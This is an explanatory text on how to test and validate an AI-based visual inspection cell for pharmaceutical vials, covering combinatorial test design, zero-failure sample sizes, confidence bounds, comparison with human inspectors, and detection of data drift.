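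Some of these were real problems that the ordinary check had missed, such as unstable grasps and minor collisions. But the researchers chose the tolerances from the distances they had observed. The 10 cm tolerance was at about the 20th percentile of those distances, so a high count was almost inevitable. A plant would do better to base its tolerance on the task, for instance on the gap between neighbouring vials.

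### Covering combinations

A system can handle conditions separately but fail when they occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of software that finds lane markings in fog and in a blurred image, but not when the image is both foggy and blurred. In Wan and Wang's data, on questions that the Qwen models had passed under each change alone, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, but those failures were spread over 26% to 29% of the questions.

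Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten conditions that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But six tests are enough to cover all four settings of every pair (both on, both off, and each one on without the other). Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives a formula for the smallest number of tests that covers every pair among *k* on/off conditions. It is the smallest *N* for which there are at least *k* ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ items from *N* − 1. Five tests can therefore cover at most four conditions, and six can cover at most ten.

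Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, describe how to build the array. Test 1 has every condition on. Each condition is also on in a different pair of the other five tests. Five tests form exactly ten pairs, one for each condition.

| Test | Conditions that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
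| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Each condition is on in test 1 and in a different pair of the other five tests. Any two conditions are therefore both on in test 1, and each is on in at least one test where the other is off. Their two pairs cover at most four of the other five tests, so both conditions are off in at least one.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three or more conditions. A and B are on together only in tests 1 and 2, and C is on in both, so a failure that needs A and B without C never appears. One condition can also hide the effect of others. If D is a lost database connection that stops the cell, the cell stops in tests 1 and 2, and the model never examines a vial with both A and B. Conditions that stop the system therefore need separate tests.

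Covering combinations of more conditions takes more tests. Choi and colleagues show that 12 tests cover every combination of settings for any three of 11 conditions, and that 24 tests do the same for any four of 12. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures studied, and that nearly all involved no more than six. It concludes that testing pairs of factors is not enough.

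That research, from 1999 to 2004, predates today's neural networks. With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise arrays exposed 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions in the two Qwen models that Wan and Wang tested. Testing the strongest damage first exposed 65% and 68%. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed exposed about 80%, almost as many as ordering them by the same model's failures on other photographs. A plant that has already tested an earlier model should therefore use those results to choose its combinations. Arif and colleagues predict the results of three-way and four-way tests from simpler ones, with an aggregate error below 7%. Such predictions can help testers decide what to run, but they are a poor substitute for test results in a release file.

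### How much does the list leave out?

The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If the plant has sorted its last 800 defective vials by kind, and eight kinds appear only once, the estimate is 8/800, or 1%. This is reasonable because if someone removed one of the 800 vials at random, the chance that its kind did not appear among the rest would be exactly 8/800. With 20 defective vials a day, the plant should expect a new kind about every five days.

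Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend this idea from unseen cases to cases with too few examples. They divide the conditions of use into states *x*, where *P*(*x*) is the probability of a state and *N*ₙ(*x*) is how often it appears among *n* observations. The blind-spot mass is

*B*ₙ(τ) = the sum of *P*(*x*) over all states with *N*ₙ(*x*) < τ,

where τ is the minimum number of examples that the developers want for each state. With τ = 1, it is the share of future cases that belong to unseen states, which Good–Turing estimates. With τ = 5, the researchers report a blind-spot mass of about 95% in two very different data sets. One had 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors, covering 12 activities, and the other had 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code.

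This agreement may be due more to how finely they divided the data than to the general property of machine learning they infer from it. For 95% of 1,674 recordings to fall in states with four recordings or fewer, there must be at least about 400 states, and almost any data set will look sparse if it is divided into enough states. The reported curves also use observed frequencies for *P*(*x*), which gives unseen states a probability of zero and so leaves out the cases Good–Turing is meant to estimate.

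The theory further assumes that the observations are independent and come from the conditions of use. In a third data set, each five-second recording overlaps the next by half. Pal and colleagues also derive what they call an accuracy ceiling:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-covered states + *B* × accuracy on thinly covered states.

The equation is correct, but a high *B* lowers accuracy only if the model does worse on thinly covered states, which testers would have to measure. The method seems most useful for finding gaps, such as a combination of product and defect type with fewer than five test vials.

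Neither estimate identifies the missing cases or allows for a future that differs from the past. If the plant changes its glass supplier next year, the last 800 defects may be a poor guide. The first requirement in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) is that test cases cover all essential scenarios in the original design. The paper mentions the classification tree method, common in the car industry, in which engineers split the input into aspects such as weather and road type and divide each aspect into classes. The tree is complete only for the aspects that the engineers thought of.

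The same limit applies to any list made at design time. FMEA has a further gap in that it aims at broad coverage rather than long chains of causes, according to *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025). For example, a cleaning cloth might leave a film on the lens, the film makes the camera lengthen its exposure, and the longer exposure blurs the vials when the line runs fast. Maintenance staff may know of such a chain when the designers don't, so it is worth including them when the team writes the list.

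### One case from hazard to written test

The lamp has the highest score in the cell's analysis, so the team writes that test first. All figures are again illustrative.

| Part of the test | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The lamp dims with age and the model accepts cracked vials |
| Material | 900 sound and 100 cracked vials, none of them used in training |
| Condition | A technician sets the lamp to 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of its reference output, using a light meter |
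| Duration | All 1,000 vials at each level, in the same order |
| Run 1 | Automatic stop disabled; measure sensitivity and specificity at each level |
| Run 2 | Automatic stop enabled; measure how many vials pass before the alarm |
| Required response | No alarm at 100%. At every level where sensitivity in run 1 was below the approved limit, an alarm within 500 vials, a stop, and a hold on all vials since the level changed |
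| Void if | The light meter differs from the set level by more than two percentage points |

The team needs two runs because the detector would otherwise stop the cell before anyone could measure how badly the model performs in dim light. The team dims the real lamp and leaves the camera's automatic exposure on because the camera might compensate, making the pictures noisier but no darker. A detector that measures only brightness would then miss the fault.

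The technician dims the lamp in minutes, but a lamp ageing in use may fade over months. A detector that compares today's pictures with last week's could pass this test and still miss the slow fade, so the team should add a case in which the reference pictures have been dimming too.

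## How is a pass defined, and how many tests are enough?

In the lamp test, the cell must raise an alarm, stop and hold the affected vials. It could pass once by luck, so the acceptance criteria must also state how reliably it has to respond. A full criterion for any failure condition has five parts. The limits here are illustrative.

| Part | What the testers measure | Limit for the dimming lamp |
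|---|---|---|
| Performance kept | Share of cracked vials caught, at every light level at which the cell may keep running | At least 90% |
| Detection rate | Share of dimming episodes that set off the alarm | At least 95% |
| Detection delay | Vials inspected between the start of an episode and the alarm | At most 500 |
| Correct fallback | Share of alarms after which the cell stops and holds every vial since the change | At least 95% |
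| False alarm rate | Share of normal shifts with an alarm | At most 5% |

A cell that stops at every vial and calls a person is useless, but it can meet the first four limits. It never accepts a cracked vial, it raises the alarm at the first vial after the lamp dims, and it always stops correctly. It fails only the fifth limit, because it also stops at every normal vial. The unit of that limit matters too, because a limit of 1% of vials, instead of 5% of shifts, would allow 100 stops a day in a cell that inspects 10,000 vials a day.

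*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) measures this trade-off for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. The researchers set the threshold just high enough to stop every under-18 in the test, then count how many adults it also stops. With 600 simulated minors, the threshold had to be 26.9 years, and 29% of the adults would have needed a manual check. A single badly misjudged minor had pushed the threshold that high. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can make the system look more reliable than it is. A plant should choose the threshold on validation data and then test it on new vials.

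Abstaining can also inflate an accuracy figure. FDA describes two hypothetical devices that use the same model to detect skin disease in phone photographs, but device A discards more photographs as low quality. Suppose A discards 200 of 1,000 photographs and gets 95% of the rest right, while B discards 50 and gets 90% right. A's accuracy is higher, but some of the photographs it discarded may have been clear pictures of difficult cases. FDA recommends checking how many cases the device discards and recalculating accuracy, counting them all as errors. A then scores 76.0% and B 85.5%.

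### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough tests that a system failing at rate *p* would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

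(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1%, this is 298.1, so the testers need 299 tests without a failure. A useful approximation is 3/*p*.

If the plan allows one failure, a bad system has two ways to pass, with no failures or with exactly one. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

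| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, no failures allowed | Tests needed, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Allowing one failure requires more tests but makes a good system more likely to pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests on average has a 74% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure, and a 92% chance of having at most one failure in 473. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, much closer to the 1% limit, those chances fall to 22% and 32%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, also finds that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the failure rate approaches the limit.

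Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan to run 299 tests and allow no failures, but one test fails, so they run another 174 to reach the 473 required when one failure is allowed. A system with a true failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The same problem arises whenever testers decide whether to continue after looking at the results, unless they use a statistical method designed for such decisions.

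### What if some tests fail?

When some tests fail, testers can calculate an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is exactly 5%. If none of *n* tests fail, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The lamp test used 100 cracked vials. If the model misses five at full brightness, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the upper bound on its miss rate is 10.2%. The results therefore support a sensitivity of only 89.8%, so the cell fails the 90% limit. To pass, the model can miss at most four vials.

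*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same rule for language-model agents, which pass only if the lower confidence bound on their success rate is above the threshold. The FDA says a comparison based on the measured rate alone is generally not acceptable for a study's main analysis. The agency typically uses two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side. With those intervals, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 368 tests without a failure instead of 299.

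### Why 299 photographs of one vial are not 299 tests

A model that detects a crack in one photograph of a vial will probably detect it in the next photograph of the same vial. At a hospital pharmacy in Lyon, Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, put each of 16 vials through an automated inspection machine 30 times. Of the six vials containing glass particles or stopper fragments, the machine caught the three 50 ml vials every time and missed the three 10 ml vials every time. If the researchers had tested only one of those 50 ml vials, 299 inspections might have produced no misses and a bound on the miss rate below 1%. Repetition was more informative for the vials with textile fibres, which the machine missed in 43% to 90% of inspections.

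A common approximation for the number of independent tests is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of photographs per vial and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vial. With 30 photographs of each of ten vials and a correlation of 0.5, 300 photographs are worth about 19 independent tests. With a correlation of 1, they are worth ten.

The same thing happens with several scans of one patient or several invoices from one supplier. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends calculating uncertainty from the largest unit that links results, such as the customer or supplier. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by AI agents, has 40 tasks with three versions each and groups the versions by task when comparing models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.5%, but the difference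 was not statistically significant.

For the lamp, what counts as one test depends on which part of the criterion is being tested. Showing the model 100 cracked vials at 70% brightness tests the model 100 times but the alarm only once, because the lamp dimmed only once. Demonstrating that the alarm detects at least 95% of dimming episodes takes 59 separate episodes without a missed alarm, ideally with different products and rates of dimming. Demonstrating that false alarms occur in fewer than 5% of shifts takes 59 normal shifts without an alarm, or about 20 days if the plant runs three shifts a day.

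### From the challenge set to real use

Testers add rare conditions to a challenge set, so those conditions are much more common there than in normal production. The overall pass rate therefore does not predict how often the system will fail in use. To estimate that, testers multiply the failure rate under each condition by how often the condition occurs in production, then add the results. In this illustrative example, a failure is any wrong decision about a vial.

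| Condition | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of production | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 400 | 4 | 1% | 97% | 0.970% |
| Dim lamp | 300 | 30 | 10% | 2% | 0.200% |
| Label scrap on the glass | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.045% |
| No fill weight | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.020% |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 6.4% | 100% | 1.235% |

The cell fails 6.4% of the tests but would make wrong decisions on about 1.2% of vials in production.

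This estimate depends on the share of production under each condition, and those shares also need evidence. If the lamp is dim for 10% of production instead of 2%, and normal conditions make up 89%, the estimate rises to almost 2%. When the shares are unknown or keep changing, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* advises reporting each condition separately instead of inventing a mix.

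The two purposes also require different tests. Most failures in use come from normal vials, and with four failures in 400 tests, the upper bound on the normal failure rate is still about 2.3%, so the plant should run more normal tests to estimate the overall rate more precisely. It needs more tests with the fill weight missing, however rare that condition is, to find out whether the cell can handle it.

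### Comparison with human inspectors

The draft Annex 22 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To test this, the company compares the two detection rates and calculates a confidence bound on the difference. If the rule allows no loss in detection, a model exactly as good as the inspectors will pass only about 5% of the time, however many vials the company tests, because its measured rate will rarely exceed theirs by enough to rule out a slightly lower true rate.

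Statisticians deal with this by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that the company will accept. The model passes if the lower confidence bound on its detection rate minus the inspectors' rate is above minus the margin. If the inspectors and the model see separate sets of vials, the number of defective vials needed in each set is roughly

6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂ + margin)²,

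where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true detection rates of the model and the inspectors. The factor 6.2 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the model passes. If both detect 90% of defects, a margin of five percentage points takes about 450 vials per set and a margin of two points takes about 2,800. A model that really detects 95% could pass with no margin at all on about 340.

The margin must be justified by the potential harm, so it should be tighter for cracks than for scuffs. Testing both on the same vials usually reduces the number of vials needed and prevents either from getting an easier set. The FDA asks for this kind of comparison, on the same patients or data.

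### Seeded kits and the Knapp test

Ordinary production contains too few defects for such a comparison. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide for makers of injectable medicines, mentions having people re-inspect 5,000 units that a machine has already checked. In the invented cell, 5,000 vials would contain about ten defective ones. Plants therefore also build seeded kits that mix good units with units that have known defects. Defective units usually make up only about 10% of a kit, because inspectors who see too many defects start to expect them.

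The standard comparison is the Knapp test, which Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*, introduced. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma used it at a site in France:

1. Five inspectors each checked the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 results per unit.
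2. For each unit, the company calculated the share of inspections that rejected it.
3. Units that people rejected at least 70% of the time formed the "reject zone". The average rejection rate in this zone was the human benchmark.
4. The machine inspected the kit repeatedly. Its average rejection rate for the same units had to be at least as high as the benchmark.

LEO Pharma then checked the saved images, about 4,000 sequences in the first tests, to make sure the machine had rejected the units because of particles and not harmless bubbles.

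A machine can pass on its average and still miss some defects more often than people do. Suppose people reject four defective vials 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The first three are in the reject zone and average 90%. A machine that rejects the four vials 100%, 100%, 72% and 10% of the time passes because it averages 90.7% on the first three. It does worse than people on the third vial and also on the fourth, which doesn't count because it is outside the reject zone. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing results by defect category, which helps if the third vial represents a category of its own.

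Another problem is that A3P's method treats a repeat inspection of the same vial as equivalent to an inspection of a new one. To find how many times to inspect the kit, it divides a number from a statistical table by the number of units in the reject zone. With a benchmark of 88%, that gives 12 inspections for 80 units or 31 for 30 units, so the total number of unit inspections is similar in both cases. The results from Lyon show how wrong it can be to treat the two as equivalent, and a plant should add defective vials before it adds inspections.

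Posset and colleagues also say that a kit may leave out good units when the company tests a machine against fixed detection rates, since machines don't get tired or biased. But a machine that rejects everything would pass a test with such a kit, so the company needs a separate test for false rejects. For human inspectors, the guide recommends limiting false rejects, for example to 5–10%.

### What if the human baseline is unknown or poor?

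ISPE (2025) proposes requiring performance "equivalent or higher" than that of the procedure or tests the model replaces. Measured baselines are scarce, and ISPE warns that introducing AI may also change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible.

Sites without a benchmark will have to create one, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. A seeded kit makes this practical, and the plant can use the same kit with the lamp at 70% brightness to test how well people inspect in dim light. Posset and colleagues argue that nervousness during a qualification test offsets fatigue. If so, inspectors may do better in the test than at the end of an ordinary shift, and the benchmark would be too high. That is a safer error than a benchmark that is too low, because it holds the model to a higher standard.

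In Lyon, three technicians caught every defect in 30 inspections of ten defective vials. Even if all 30 inspections were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 9.5%. The technicians had also trained on the same collection of vials. A company that used their 100% detection rate as its benchmark would be requiring perfection based on weak evidence.

A poor baseline creates the opposite danger, because a poor model can match it. The company can avoid this by setting a second limit based on harm and applying whichever is stricter. If 20 defective vials arrive each day and the plant can tolerate releasing at most one on average, the model needs a sensitivity of 95%, even if people catch only 80%. When no comparison is possible, the company has to rely on the harm-based limit alone.

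### Subgroups and many simultaneous tests

A limit for all defects combined can hide poor results on one type, so each important subgroup needs its own limit and enough tests. Ruling out a 1% miss rate for five defect types takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 defective vials. For the defect type that yields 26 examples a year, catching all 26 shows only that the miss rate is below 10.9%.

Having many limits also makes a good cell more likely to fail by chance. Suppose the cell must meet 20 limits, each tested at 95% confidence. A cell that breaches one limit still has at most a 5% chance of release, because it would have to pass that test by luck. But a good cell with a 95% chance of passing each test has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 if the results are independent. Testers should address this by using larger samples rather than by relaxing the limits after a failure.

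The risk of a wrong pass increases when the company can choose among the results. If it tests 20 products and releases the cell for whichever pass, the chance that at least one unacceptable product passes by luck can reach 64%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk among the 20 products, leaving 0.25% for each. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 597 tests per product instead of 299. Holm's method, which *LEAF* uses, is less strict. It applies the 0.25% level only to the strongest result, divides the 5% by 19 for the next, and continues until a result fails.

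### Using the same test set again

Developers can also get a lucky pass by trying repeatedly. If ten versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each faces 299 new tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes. Reusing the same 299 vials makes the versions' results more alike, which reduces this kind of luck, but developers can then learn which vials the model missed and fix those errors without improving the model on other vials.

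This is why the number of times a company has used its test data matters. The final test of a repaired model should use new vials. The vials it missed earlier are still useful for checking that the old errors have not returned, but they no longer give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends keeping a sealed test set for the final confirmation.

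### Averages and worst-case limits

A combined score lets good results in one area compensate for bad results in another. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a release test for robot control software, calculates such a score but also sets five separate limits. Three of them require the robot to grasp successfully at least 92% of the time, drop no more than 3% of objects and have no collisions. The robot passes only if it meets all five, so speed can't make up for a collision.

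A minimum score for the worst subgroup can mislead when the subgroups are small. Suppose a model catches 95% of defects in each of 20 subgroups, and the plant tests 20 defective vials from each. The chance that at least one subgroup scores below 90% is still 79%. A low score in a small subgroup is a reason to test more vials from that subgroup, under a rule set in advance in the test plan.

A limit of zero has the opposite problem, because it is easier to meet with fewer tests. Fifty runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 5.8%, so the plan also has to specify the number of runs.

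## How can drift be tested before the system is in use?

A test result describes performance on the data that the testers used, but drift can make later data, or data from another site, different. Testers cannot photograph future vials, so they either set aside part of their existing data to stand in for future data or deliberately change some data. They then measure how far performance falls and whether a detector signals the change soon enough. Drift affects many inputs at once, so a single unusual vial requires a different test.

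### What can change

Let *x* be an input, such as a photograph, and *y* the correct answer, such as "cracked". P(*x*) describes how common each input is, P(*y*) how common each answer is, and P(*y* given *x*) how likely each answer is for a particular input.

| What changes | In symbols | Example in the invented cell |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(*x*) changes, P(*y* given *x*) stays the same | A new supplier's glass is greener, but a crack is still a crack |
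| The frequency of the answers | P(*y*) changes, P(*x* given *y*) stays the same | A worn conveyor cracks 1% of vials instead of 0.1%, and the cracks look the same as before |
| The relation between input and answer | P(*y* given *x*) changes | The plant tightens its rules, and a 0.4 mm scratch now counts as a defect |

The categories are not fully separate. As Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, point out, Bayes' theorem connects them:

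P(*y* given *x*) = P(*x* given *y*) × P(*y*) / P(*x*).

Suppose a faint line appears in the photographs of 90% of cracked vials and 1% of sound ones. If 0.1% of vials are cracked, a vial with a line has an 8% chance of being cracked. If 1% are cracked, the chance is 48%, even though cracks look the same as before. A threshold that suited the first rate may not suit the second.

A change of rules is the hardest case for a detector. The photographs look the same before and after the new scratch rule, so anything a detector calculates from them alone has the same distribution too. After the change, the detector will raise alarms no more often than it raised false alarms before, even with more photographs or better statistics.

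In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 drift detectors on seven real data sets. They shuffled each data set to remove existing drift, introduced a change at a random point, and ran 50 trials for each type of change. One detector, which used only the input features, ranked first on every data set when the researchers abruptly scrambled the order of the features. But its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when they relabelled one class as another and left the inputs unchanged.

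Detecting a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers requires those answers, which often arrive late. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of this delay with a detector that uses both inputs and answers. The detector found the change after 1,300 cases when the answers arrived at once, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

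Confirmed results can also be scarce. The plant needs results for about 220 defective vials to have a 90% chance of detecting a drop in the cell's sensitivity from 95% to 90%, with a 5% false alarm rate. At 20 defective vials a day, that takes 11 days, even if people find every defect. Running a kit of known defects through the cell is much faster and can reveal a worn lamp, but the kit contains only old defects with their old verdicts, so it can't test how the cell handles a new kind of crack.

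### Holding out periods and sites

The simplest design is to train the model on older data and test it on the most recent data. A random split hides drift because it mixes old and new data in both the training and test sets. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They developed the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 to August 2020, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

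One held-out period shows the effect of only one set of changes, so it helps to repeat the test with the split between training and test data at several dates. In experiments on dated records, Leest and colleagues ended the training period after 30%, 40% or 50% of the record and tested on up to 20 later batches each time.

Testing on a whole site, production line or machine that was left out of training shows how the system performs somewhere new. The direction of the move can matter. In Toronto, models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not the other way. For patients aged 65 or older, moving from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

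The deviation tool that Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online went from a sterile manufacturing site to a packaging site without such a test, and it rated some high-risk deviations there too low. The company could have tested it with little effort by running it on, say, 30 old packaging deviations that experts had already rated as high risk. A detector that compared the wording of the two sites' reports would probably have raised an alarm too, but it could not have shown that the ratings were wrong. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its training data.

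### Artificial shifts and replayed changes

Held-out data contain only the changes that happened to occur, so testers also add artificial shifts in steps. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* describes this for a model that predicts risk from continuous glucose readings. Adding or subtracting 5 mg/dL had only a mild effect. Adding 20 mg/dL caused no notable drop in AUROC but a significant drop in sensitivity. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Lowering every score equally keeps the ranking but pushes some patients below the warning threshold. Testers should therefore measure performance at the threshold the system will use.

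Replaying a past change uses real data, and the date of the change is known. Subasri and colleagues replayed several changes. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, although an engineer might well have guessed that this change would matter. At another hospital, changes in the number of two other blood tests caused a detectable shift, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12.

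The length of the comparison period also mattered. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a moving 14-day window. For the vial cell, the maintenance log would supply the dates of lamp replacements, changes of glass supplier and camera updates. The plant can replay a supplier's update to a purchased model in the same way if it still has both versions.

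### How detectors compare old and new data

Most detectors that work without correct answers compare a reference sample with a recent one. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit scoring, does this for one feature at a time. Testers sort the reference values of a feature, such as image brightness, into bins and record the share *q*ⱼ in each bin. They then sort the new values into the same bins, which gives the shares *P*ⱼ, and calculate

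PSI = the sum over all bins of (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*P*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ).

Suppose each of five brightness bins held 20% of the reference vials, and the new shares are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The population stability index is then 0.135. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports that, by custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

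These thresholds ignore the sample size. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) shows that when nothing has changed, the index is distributed approximately as (1/*n* + 1/*m*) times a chi-squared variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes and *B* is the number of bins. That variable averages *B* − 1, so with ten bins, 50 new vials and a very large reference sample, the index averages about 9/50 = 0.18 by chance alone.

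The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares reference values with new values without grouping them into bins. For every value *z*, testers calculate the share of reference values at or below *z* and the share of new values at or below *z*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.

This test takes sample size into account, so with a large sample it can flag a change too small to matter in practice. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test flags this change with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001.

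Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares old and new inputs across many features at once. It scores the similarity of two inputs as 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. Testers add the average similarity among the old inputs to the average among the new ones, then subtract twice the average between old and new. The result is near zero if nothing has changed. To see how large a value could arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffle all the inputs together, split them into two groups and recalculate.

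The last common method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Testers train it on half of each sample and test it on the other half. If the two held-out halves are equal in size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 held-out photographs, 113 or more correct answers would be significant at the 5% level. Oda warns against giving the classifier any feature that always increases with time, since such a feature separates any two periods. In the cell, a batch number visible in the photograph would have the same effect.

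### How well do the detectors work?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods of detecting drift in an early study, *Failing Loudly* (2018). They altered two standard collections of small images by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class, among other changes. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, and allowed each detector a 5% false alarm rate. Because images contain so many pixels, most methods first reduced each one to a few numbers. The table gives the share of changes that some of the detectors found.

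| Detector and shifts | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's outputs, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images, all shifts | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier of old against new, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's outputs, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
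| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's outputs, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Testing the model's own outputs, which every system already produces, worked best overall. With 100 images, this method detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. If only one of a plant's ten products gets new glass, running the detector on each product separately may therefore work better, although each sample then takes longer to collect.

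*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested for false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring without drift, using census records with 14 features. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records, and on none with 300. The chi-squared formula explains most of this. With 50 records and ten bins, a single feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so at least one of 14 features almost certainly will.

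The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected large changes in people's ages on up to 90% of days. With default settings, MMD almost never detected those changes. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction for testing many features greatly reduces false alarms, but the counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without it.

Other detectors track the model's errors, which requires knowing the correct answers. Their results depend heavily on the model. On one simulated data set, Iovine and colleagues found that a detector called DDM gave a false alarm every 238,456 cases with one model and every 1,408 with another. A plant should therefore test its detector together with the model it plans to release.

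Average delay can also mislead, because it usually leaves out the drifts that a detector missed. With a third model, DDM had the shortest average delay in the comparison, 358 cases, but missed 80% of the drifts. Iovine and colleagues found gradual drift harder to detect than abrupt drift, and so did Cerqueira and colleagues. This is another reason to include the slowly fading lamp in the tests.

### Delay against false alarms

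A detector that waits for more data makes fewer mistakes but raises the alarm later. In this illustrative example, the cell's detector averages the brightness of *n* vials and raises an alarm if the average is too low. It is meant to catch a drop of 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much brightness normally varies between vials.

If the vials are independent, the average of *n* vials has a standard deviation of 1/√*n* on this scale. For a false alarm rate of 0.001 per window of *n* vials, the threshold must be 3.09/√*n* below the reference. For a 90% chance of detecting the drop, the true average must be another 1.28/√*n* below the threshold. The two distances together must equal 0.2, so

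*n* = (3.09 + 1.28)² / 0.2² ≈ 478 vials.

At 10,000 vials a day, the detector completes about 21 windows a day and gives a false alarm about once every 48 days. Other false alarm rates give the following results.

| False alarm rate per window | Vials per window | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 215 | 10 hours |
| 0.01 | 326 | 3.3 days |
| 0.001 | 478 | 48 days |
| 0.0001 | 626 | 626 days |

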